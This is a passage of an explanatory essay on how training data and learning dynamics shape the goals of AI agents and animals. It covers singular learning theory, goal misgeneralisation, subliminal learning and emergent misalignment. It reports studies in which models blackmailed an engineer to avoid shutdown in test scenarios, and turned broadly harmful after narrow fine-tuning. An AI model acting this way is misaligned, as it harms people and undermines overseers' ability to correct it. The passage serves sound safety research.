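Abdel Sadek and colleagues had already proved that an unintended policy can score very close to the optimum when situations that distinguish it from the intended one are rare. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals differ on only 1% of levels, ignoring the intended goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore end with either policy. The inequality adds a reason to expect the unintended policy if it is simpler.

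The numbers in the table don't match real training, however. Elliott and colleagues relate the two kinds of learning by treating n as the number of episodes seen so far. Each update of their network used 9,600 episodes, so with α at 0.6 the formula predicts that the learner will prefer the cheese before the first update is complete. In the run they show in detail, the mouse was still in phase 2 after about 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes, which is roughly 4,000 times later than the formula predicts. Elliott and colleagues make only qualitative predictions, and the lower-order terms, errors in the estimates of λ and the arbitrary units of reward all affect the calculation. Still, a gap this large suggests that the timing depended mainly on how gradient descent moves through parameter space.

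The earlier transition, from phase 1 to phase 2, points the same way. Across their runs, Elliott and colleagues could predict its timing to within about 9% from a simple formula:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, this gives about 990 updates. Lowering γ makes the transition earlier, as we would expect, because delays then reduce the value of rewards more. But raising α by 0.1 postpones it by about 69 updates. Elliott and colleagues had argued that a higher α gives the agent a stronger incentive to leave phase 1, which would make a Bayesian learner switch earlier.

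They extend this to AI safety, where theoretical guarantees usually assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy and that such a policy is safe. Suppose every policy with a regret above 0.001 is unsafe, and training lasts a million episodes. Then (n / log n)δG is 72 for a policy just over the limit, so the learner could prefer that policy if its λ was lower by more than 72. The λ values of the mouse's phases differed by more than that. The same inequality can also lead the learner to prefer the intended behaviour when that behaviour is the simpler one.

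Elliott and colleagues suggest that similar trade-offs might explain other failures. A model that learns to predict human ratings might learn that longer answers are better, because that is simpler than recognising quality. An agent trained in many environments might gather resources in all of them, because one general habit is simpler than many separate plans. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers have not measured λ for either case.

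### Choosing situations that expose the wrong goal

Designers can make the unintended policy less attractive by training on situations where the two policies differ, which increases δG. They may not know which situations those are, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary benefits from choosing mazes with the cheese far from the corner, and the mouse then trains on those. They proved that if the adversary is ideal and the agent comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's average return under any mixture of the levels is within ε of the best possible. A policy that only seeks the corner cannot meet this bound if its return on some level is more than ε below the best possible.

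In the experiments, when 1% of the corner maze levels were revealing, standard training failed but all the adversarial methods worked. The best method could edit levels and was given the true maximum return for each. It worked in all three tasks at every positive percentage tested, down to 0.001%. When it used estimates of the maximum return instead, it did worse than standard training on the task with keys and chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in that task, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short of the maximum.

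The method also relies on the designers' reward being correct in the unusual situations the adversary finds, and on those situations being available in training. The adversary couldn't find revealing levels when none existed and the edits couldn't create any. The situations in which an AI model makes its most consequential decisions may likewise be hard to reproduce in training.

### Baker's planting agent

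Baker had begun a reinforcement-learning project before Elliott and colleagues published their theory. In *What and Why*, Baker (2024) argued that this field had many theories and experiments, but few experiments that tested the theories. He first studied how an agent learned one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. The agent's reward rose in one sudden jump, while its methods changed only subtly, and he judged the results too simple for a separate paper.

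Baker then moved to Craftax, a survival game that rewards an agent for unlocking achievements. One achievement is placing a plant, and only the first plant earns a reward. In a proposal on Manifund, a site where people apply for grants, he reports that after the agent discovered this reward, it began placing plants all the time, then gradually cut back to one. He says this pattern was consistent. In the terms of shard theory, the contexts that trigger a habit expand suddenly when the agent first finds a reward, and shrink as it learns which of its actions led to it.

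If we had examined the agent partway through this process, we might have concluded that it valued plants for their own sake. The pattern would also fit a move from a simple policy to a more complex one, since an agent that plants only once has to track whether it has already planted. But Baker doesn't report measurements of λ or how many plants the agent placed. He planned to submit the work to AAAI, an AI conference, but it is unclear whether he published the results.

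### From the grid to larger systems

Elliott and colleagues identified the mouse's policies by looking at its behaviour across many training runs. They then wrote a program that detects each policy by measuring how far the network's move probabilities are from it. The detection is fairly robust, but someone had to describe the policies first. Another policy, which is optimal only when the mouse is on one side of the cheese, turned up in a few runs. The theory can rank policies once we have a list of them and an estimate of λ for each, but it doesn't supply the list. A person can recognise "goes to the corner" at a glance in a grid, but nobody could list the policies open to a language model in this way.

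The link between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent is also unproved, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge. The staircases of regret and λ are evidence for some connection, and researchers have seen staged learning in chess programs and in mice. But a staircase alone is compatible with other explanations. Deep linear networks, for example, also learn one pattern after another, and this can be explained without free energy.

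Even the network in the experiment doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires smooth functions, but the network uses ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. The proof also requires that some setting of the parameters gives an exactly optimal policy, but this network gives every move a nonzero probability, so it can only approach the optimal policy. These mismatches probably matter little in practice, but they show that the theory still relies on idealised assumptions.

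Random environments are a more serious omission, since most of the world involves chance. The omission matters less when a language model writes a proof and a program checks it. Each new token is added to the text so far, so nothing in the environment is random. The environment does involve chance when the model searches the web, deals with people or receives ratings from them.

Size is another obstacle. The mouse's network has roughly 200,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Training the mouse's network took about three hours on one graphics processor, but estimating λ at a single point in training took about five hours. Researchers would also need far more episodes to get reliable estimates when rewards are rare and responses are long.

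Language models also differ from the mouse in their starting point. In the formula, the learner's prior is a minor term that matters less as episodes accumulate, though Elliott and colleagues note that it can matter a great deal when episodes are few. A language model's final policy may depend more on its habits from pre-training than on how simple the policy would be for a network learning it from scratch.

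## Tracing a language model's dispositions to its training data

To predict what a language model will pursue, we would need to know how its training data produced its habits. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure (the algorithms and representations it learns), which determines how the network behaves in new situations. Developers who want a well-behaved model mostly work on the data and hope that the right structure forms. The paper therefore regards alignment training as an indirect way of programming a model.

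Indirect programming can fail even if the intended behaviour is the single best solution to the training data. When data are limited, the free energy formula can favour a simpler solution with a higher loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this problem with human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A rule of thumb that gives the right answer in most training examples could need far fewer effective parameters than the intended behaviour.

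They also consider the objection that developers may not need a theory, since machine learning has advanced this far by trial and error. They reply that early engineers built steam engines the same way, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that one is achievable.

### Measuring one component

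The local learning coefficient, λ, is a single number for a whole network, so it can't show where in the network a disposition lies. In 2024, George Wang and colleagues restricted it to one component, such as an attention head, a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The sampling program holds all the other parameters, u, at their trained values u\* and varies only the component's own parameters, v. It records how much the loss rises:

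φ = L(u\*, v) − L(u\*, v\*)

If φ stays small while v varies widely, the component has a low λ. George Wang and colleagues studied the 3-million-parameter language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. They identified five of its 16 attention heads as the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text.

The next step is to connect a component to the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, did this with a quantity called the susceptibility. (This is the same Baker who hopes to prove that two learners share values.) Suppose we replace a small share h of the training data with text from another source, such as legal documents. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases, up to a constant factor. Baker and colleagues show that

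χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the new source, and the covariance is over parameter settings sampled near the trained network. The minus sign appears because a Bayesian learner gives less weight to settings that predict the data badly. When legal text enters the mix, settings that are bad at legal text lose weight. If φ was high in those settings, its average falls. The formula lets researchers estimate the effect of new data without retraining the network.

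We can also use a single token as the new source. Suppose four sampled settings of one head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. In the same settings, the loss on "Quill" after "Ada" rises by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 more than the overall loss does. The covariance is 0.00125, so χ is −0.00125. A negative value means damaging the head also worsens this prediction, so the head probably helps make it. A positive value suggests the head suppresses it.

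Baker and colleagues calculated these values for all 16 heads, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The largest pattern concerned where words begin and end, and accounted for 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The next pattern separated the induction circuit from the other heads in four separately trained copies of the model. This is encouraging because the calculation used no information about the circuit. But that pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The researchers could recognise it because they already knew which heads to expect, so an unfamiliar disposition might be much harder to notice.

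### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

Instead of a component's loss, φ can be the model's loss on a text we want to explain. The susceptibility then becomes a Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use to estimate how much each training example matters:

influence of example i on φ = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ)

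Here ℓ_i is the loss on training example i. If the parameter settings that predict the example well also predict the chosen text well, giving the example more weight should lower the loss on that text. An older method makes similar estimates from the curvature of the loss, but it requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible when the loss is flat in some directions, as in singular models. In practice, researchers use approximations.

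The best way to check the predictions is to retrain a network on different subsets of the data. Kreer and colleagues did this with an image classifier of about 2 million parameters, and their method predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the older method. Their method did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to difficulties with sampling.

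They also applied the method to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. It linked "She" to the French "elle", "3" to "three", and "objectives" to "goals" and "motives". These links make sense, but they concern word meanings rather than anything the model pursues. Retraining at this size was too expensive, so nobody checked whether the influences were accurate.

### Choosing data to produce a chosen solution

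If we know how data affect structure, we can try to work backwards from the structure we want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the effect of a small change in the data as

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in weight for each kind of training example, dμ lists the resulting changes in the measured structure, and χ is now a table of susceptibilities. To get a chosen dμ, they solve for the data:

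dh = χ⁺ dμ

The symbol χ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the target.

Suppose a network could learn either of two solutions, A or B, and there are two kinds of training example. Adding a unit of the first kind raises A's λ by 2 and doesn't change B's. Adding a unit of the second kind raises A's λ by 1 and B's by 3. To favour A by lowering its λ by 1 and raising B's by 1, we can remove two-thirds of a unit of the first kind and add a third of a unit of the second. This changes A's λ by −4/3 + 1/3 = −1 and B's by 3 × 1/3 = 1.

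Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the model with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, multiplied the weight of those tokens in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. When the weight was multiplied by 4, the heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

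Their second experiment is closer to the problem of the mouse that may have learned to seek the cheese or the corner. They trained small transformers to judge whether a row of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The training data left out every row that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was wrongly nested. A network could get a perfect score by checking the nesting or just by counting, and only testing it on the missing rows would show which it had learned.

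Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that affected the λ of the two solutions differently. Two kinds stood out, both near misses that either rule would reject. They generated more of each kind and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing rows |
|---|---:|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra rows that are almost correctly nested | 0.4% |
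| With extra rows that have almost equal counts | 49.7% |

The almost nested rows raised λ for networks that checked nesting and barely changed it for those that counted. As predicted, all 100 new networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet meant the almost equal rows to raise λ for the networks that counted, but these rows lowered it for every network, most of all for those that checked nesting. The change still favoured nesting, but not for the reason they had given. They suggest that the formula, which holds for very small changes in the data, may have failed for the larger changes they made.

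The adversary that looked for revealing mazes was no use when no such mazes existed. By contrast, Wang and Murfet influenced which rule the networks learned without showing them any rows on which the rules disagreed. An analogous experiment with the mouse would vary the grids but always leave the cheese in the corner. However, reweighting the data could not favour either solution in the symmetrical example of red circles and green squares, because any data in which colour and shape always match would affect both solutions equally.

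None of these papers tests a value-like disposition. They succeeded with word boundaries, repeated phrases, similar images and brackets. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) addresses the problem of model size, but a preference that appears only over a long conversation may also be harder than these patterns to express as a loss on particular tokens.

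### How a student can inherit a preference from numbers

Training data can also carry a disposition that nobody would find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had one language model, the teacher, produce training data for another, the student. In one experiment, they told the teacher to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned the student on the rest. The student became more likely to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal.

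Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the same parameters as their teacher. Let Δ_T be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of those outputs changes when each parameter changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

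Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher took a gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to the same approximation.

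A model with two parameters helps explain this. Let a be the model's liking for owls, and let its output on number prompts be a + b. Teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. The student is trained only to match that output. Raising a and raising b reduce its error equally, so with η at 0.5, training raises both to 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student had started from other parameters, where its number output was b − a, the same training would have lowered a to −0.05.

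*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first training step, and only if the teacher's change affects the outputs that the student imitates. After many steps, the student may reproduce those outputs through changes unrelated to the teacher's disposition. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because a prompt made the teacher love owls without changing its parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this case better. It suggests that a prompt can act like a vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce that vector.

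Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They trained a teacher model to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, and left three spare outputs out of this training. A student with the same starting parameters then learned to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit, but it recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 runs, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

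The student's updates were almost at right angles to the ones that would have directly taught it to recognize digits. The cosine between them averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps, and these small contributions added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs just as well. A developer could use this as a safeguard only if they already knew which disposition to remove.

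In language models, the effect depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined the common practice of freezing a model's original parameters and training a small addition to them. The effect varied greatly with the size of that addition, called its rank. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For owls, the effect was strongest at rank 64. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

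The preference also depended on the prompt. The 50.4% came from tests that opened with the same standard instruction as the fine-tuning data, which identified the model as Qwen. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%. A preference that mostly disappears when one line of the prompt is removed barely counts as a value-like disposition, because such a disposition has to persist. Still, inspecting the data could not have revealed even this weak preference, so a theory that derives dispositions from data will also have to account for the starting parameters.

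### How narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on examples of insecure code. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same code appeared as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely went away, so the code alone can't have caused it.

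A model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or about everything. If every training question is about money, both solutions fit the data equally well. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is much easier for a model to reach than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

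Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved on other topics. But the schedules may all have led to the same region of parameter space, so these results don't prove that training can't reach a good narrow solution.

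A possible explanation from SLT is that the narrow solution has the higher λ, because it has to include a condition such as "only when the question is about money". If this raised λ by 1, the odds in favour of the general solution would be about 6,000 to one after 6,000 examples. A low λ also roughly corresponds to stability, meaning that the solution survives small changes to its parameters. Testing the explanation would require estimating λ for both solutions at the same loss, but Zhang and colleagues compared only losses and behaviour.

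A rival explanation is that the general solution is close to where fine-tuning starts. A model trained on a lot of fiction can already imitate a villain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal "toxic persona" feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and that adjusting it strengthens or weakens the misbehaviour.

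*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives stronger evidence. It locates a small set of directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the activations of a model without harmful fine-tuning produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. The general solution therefore seems to use directions that the model already has before fine-tuning.

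In SLT, the starting point is part of the learner's prior, which could matter more than λ when there are only a few thousand examples. We could try to separate the explanations by fine-tuning several models that differ in how readily they can play a villain. If training reaches the general solution because of its low λ, most of the models should reach it. If training reaches it because it is close to the starting point, the result should depend on the model.

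The persona explanation also accounts more easily for the security course result. A teacher who writes insecure code for a class isn't behaving badly, so the examples don't train the model to take on a malicious character. SLT is also consistent with this result, since λ depends on the data and the prompts had changed, but it doesn't predict the result unless someone measures λ in both cases.

The effect still varies too much for us to rely heavily on any explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misbehaviour spreads more readily to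 test questions whose underlying structure is similar to that of the training questions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people, and found broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers, though less than after training on the most downvoted ones.

### Alignment training that carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, studied the opposite problem, how to make good behaviour spread. Earlier tests had put Claude and other models in fictional dilemmas, called honeypots, where they could achieve a goal by acting unethically. In one, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

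Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training did not adequately cover situations like the honeypots, where the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations. They think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

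They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
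| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked it through. These data look much less like the test than the honeypots do, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that final rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

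Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence that training data can shape a value-like disposition in a leading AI model, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail in the first place.

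Training a model directly on honeypots can make it look better on a test without removing most of its misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

This is hard for any simple account of emergent misalignment to explain. Models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour also behaved badly in other situations, but training on narrow examples of good behaviour mostly improved behaviour only in situations like the examples. If general solutions always had a lower λ than narrow ones, both kinds of behaviour should have generalised. The difference may arise because the model already behaved well in most conversations, so the honeypot examples required only a small local correction. The reasoning in the better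 examples may have made a general solution easier to find, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

They found one effect that resembles the result with the security course. Some of their training examples showed good behaviour after an instruction to stop at nothing in pursuit of one's goals. Such an instruction normally makes a model behave worse, but training on good responses that followed it reduced misbehaviour more than training on good responses without it. In both cases, what a model learned from an action depended on the context.

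The values a model learns from alignment training can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how they should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. For Baker's theorem to cover a language model, the theorem's description of the learner's environment would have to include the order of the training data.

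## How brains learn what to pursue

To apply a theory of learning to a brain, researchers must first identify the brain's learning rule. The best-supported candidate for learning from reward uses an error signal that also appears in reinforcement learning algorithms.

### The reward prediction error

Suppose a learner with a value function V moves from state s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r. It can then compare its old estimate of future reward, V(s), with what it has just found out:

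δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The difference δ is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s), which brings its next estimate closer to the truth.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the mouse adds half of each error to its estimate. The sound comes at unpredictable moments, so we can treat the value of the state before it as 0. The state after the cheese also has a value of 0.

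| Trial | V(sound) before | δ when the sound comes | δ when the cheese comes | V(sound) after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error gradually moves from the cheese to the sound. If no cheese came on the fourth trial, the error at the moment it was due would be 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

Neurons that release dopamine follow much the same pattern. They fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. As *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes, the burst gradually moves to a cue that reliably predicts the reward, and firing dips if the reward doesn't come. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons signal δ. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, explains how such a signal could change behaviour.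 Dopamine reaches the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and strengthens connections that were active just before the reward.

This theory explains how an animal learns where to find reward, but it takes for granted that cheese is rewarding.

### Dopamine signals that don't track reward

Some recent findings complicate the classic account. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that learned to predict neutral cues as well as rewards. In two parts of the striatum, dopamine release correlated with errors in predicting both, so it may help animals learn which events follow others even when no reward is involved.

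Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that barely responds to reward, which they describe in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Their mice heard mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go left or right depending on the pitch. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain and did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

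Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. We can write this as

action error = 1 − P(action taken | situation)

If a mouse goes left after high tones 90% of the time, going left produces an error of 0.1. If an unfamiliar noise replaces the tones and the mouse is equally likely to go either way, the error is 0.5. Consistent with this idea, the recorded signal shrank as the mice learned and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound.

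When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail during particular choices, the mice gradually made those choices more often. But the mice did not come to prefer places where they received the same stimulation, so the stimulation seems to have strengthened a habit without being rewarding. A computer model could not learn the task from the action error alone, because that error only reinforced whatever the model already did. When combined with a reward prediction error, the action error sped up learning and gradually came to control the model's choices. Similarly, switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect on real mice early in training, but it biased their choices more and more once they were right over 65% of the time.

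This is a possible mechanism for the habits Allport described, which outlast the rewards that started them. Greenstreet and colleagues note that in primates, associations stored in the corresponding region last more than 100 days without reinforcement. To predict what an animal with such a system will do, we would need a record of its past actions as well as its rewards. But dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, and nobody yet knows how the two functions are related.

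### How individual mice learn different strategies

Animals that work for the same reward can learn to pursue it in different ways. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere et al., 2025) followed this process in mice from the first day of training. Each mouse, with its head held still, faced a screen where a striped pattern appeared on the left or right. The mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and the researchers rewarded half of the choices on those trials at random. They kept the task the same throughout, so that changes in behaviour would come from the animals' learning.

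Of the 40 mice trained, 30 reached at least 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The other ten did not get there in more than 4,300 trials. At first, the mice ignored the position of the pattern, and many favoured one side. Later, some learned to respond to patterns on both sides, but others learned about only one. For example, a mouse might choose right when the pattern was on the right and choose left the rest of the time. This rule can work perfectly, since a pattern that isn't on the right must be on the left. One-sided and balanced mice reached similar accuracy, and only their choices on the blank trials clearly distinguished them.

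A mouse's early bias predicted its strategy weeks later. Mice tended to learn about the pattern on the side they initially favoured. Those that relied on only one pattern then reversed their bias, because a mouse that looks only for the right-hand pattern has to choose left whenever that pattern is missing. The early biases probably came partly from innate preferences and partly from luck, such as which choices happened to earn water on blank trials. Luck in the first days could therefore influence how a mouse solved the task a month later.

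Liebana and colleagues also recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum throughout training. At first, it rose mainly when the mouse got water. As the mouse learned, dopamine began to rise when the mouse saw a pattern it used, and rose less when the water came, much like δ in the cheese example. Patterns the mouse ignored produced a much smaller response, even when the mouse was equally accurate on those trials. This is hard to explain if dopamine reflects all the information that predicts reward, because the mouse could also tell where to find water from the absence of a right-hand pattern. The signal seemed to include only predictions based on the patterns themselves.

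To test this explanation, the researchers inhibited dopamine release in the region throughout training in five mice. These mice still developed side biases and got faster, but their accuracy stayed around 50%. In five other mice that had already learned one-sided strategies, the researchers triggered dopamine release after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate when the pattern they relied on appeared, but did not affect their choices on blank trials. When the researchers instead gave them water after wrong choices, their behaviour changed on all kinds of trials. The brain therefore seems to learn more from water than from this one dopamine signal.

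### Why early biases persist

Liebana and colleagues reproduced these results with a small neural network. One of its inputs is 1 when the pattern is on the left, another is 1 when it is on the right, and a third is always 1 and represents everything that stays the same between trials. The network predicts the reward for each choice:

Q = W²W¹x

Here x is the list of inputs, W¹ and W² are the two layers of connection strengths (the superscripts are labels, not powers), and Q holds the predicted rewards for choosing left and right. The first layer learns from the error in the full prediction. In the second layer, the connections that carry the patterns learn from an error based only on the patterns, which matches the recorded dopamine. The connections that carry the constant input learn from a separate error.

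Having two layers makes learning slow at first. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 1 as the product ab of two connection strengths. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(1 − ab) and b in proportion to a(1 − ab). If both are 0, neither can change, even though the prediction is wrong. This is a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions, just as the ground falls away on two sides of a mountain pass. If both are 0.01, the prediction initially grows about 5,000 times more slowly than it would with a single connection.

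Liebana and colleagues worked out where the average change in the network's connections is zero. They found a series of saddle points that leads to the best solution. A network that happens to favour the right at first approaches them in this order:

| Point | What a network near it has learned |
|---|---|
| Start | Nothing |
| First | Choosing right tends to earn a reward |
| Second | Choosing right is better when the pattern is on the right, though it still mostly chooses right |
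| Third | Choose right for a right-hand pattern and left otherwise |
| End | Respond to the patterns on both sides |

While the network mostly chooses right, it mostly learns when choosing right pays off, so an early bias determines which pattern it learns about. A network that favours the left goes through mirror images of these stages, and a balanced one takes a more direct route. Learning slows near each saddle point. Simulated networks that never learned the task stayed near the first or second, which may explain why the ten mice failed.

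A one-layer version produced only balanced strategies and lacked the slow start seen in mice. The results also depend on assumptions about the wiring. For example, the network could reproduce them when only the visual pathway was fully connected, but not when every input connected to every hidden neuron.

This study comes closest to using a mathematical analysis of learning to explain differences between individual animals. But all the mice were working for water, and the analysis explains why they used different strategies to get it, but not why they wanted it or whether they came to want anything else. The researchers also chose a network that fitted their data, and they predicted a mouse's later strategy from its early behaviour, not from measurements of its brain before training. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, suggest that the model could help predict disease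 and choose treatments, but note that other dopamine-rich regions remain unexplored.

The same form of explanation might still work for values. If the one-sided mice saw patterns on both sides at once, some would probably go left and others right, even though their training had been almost identical. A theory of values would have to predict differences like this in situations outside training. Experimenters could test values more directly by offering mice two kinds of reward from the first day and checking whether early luck predicts a lasting preference for one of them.

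The mathematics here also differs from singular learning theory. It follows gradient descent step by step, as in the work on deep linear networks by Andrew Saxe, one of Liebana's co-authors. Elliott and colleagues found stages in an artificial agent too, but explained them with free energy. Since λ has no settled definition at a saddle point, the two explanations are not yet reconciled.

### Error signals for individual neurons

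Gradient descent computes a separate change for each connection in a network. Dopamine spreads to large groups of neurons at once, so it is a much less precise learning signal. MIT quotes Mark Harnett, one of its neuroscientists, calling this kind of learning "inefficient". His group looked for more precise signals.

Researchers normally don't know which neurons should become more active for an animal to do better. Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) by choosing which neurons would control the task. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten neurons in the cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. Activity in P+ rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in P− rotated it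 away. The mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn sugar water. The mice improved over two weeks of training.

The angle depended on

mean activity of P+ − mean activity of P−

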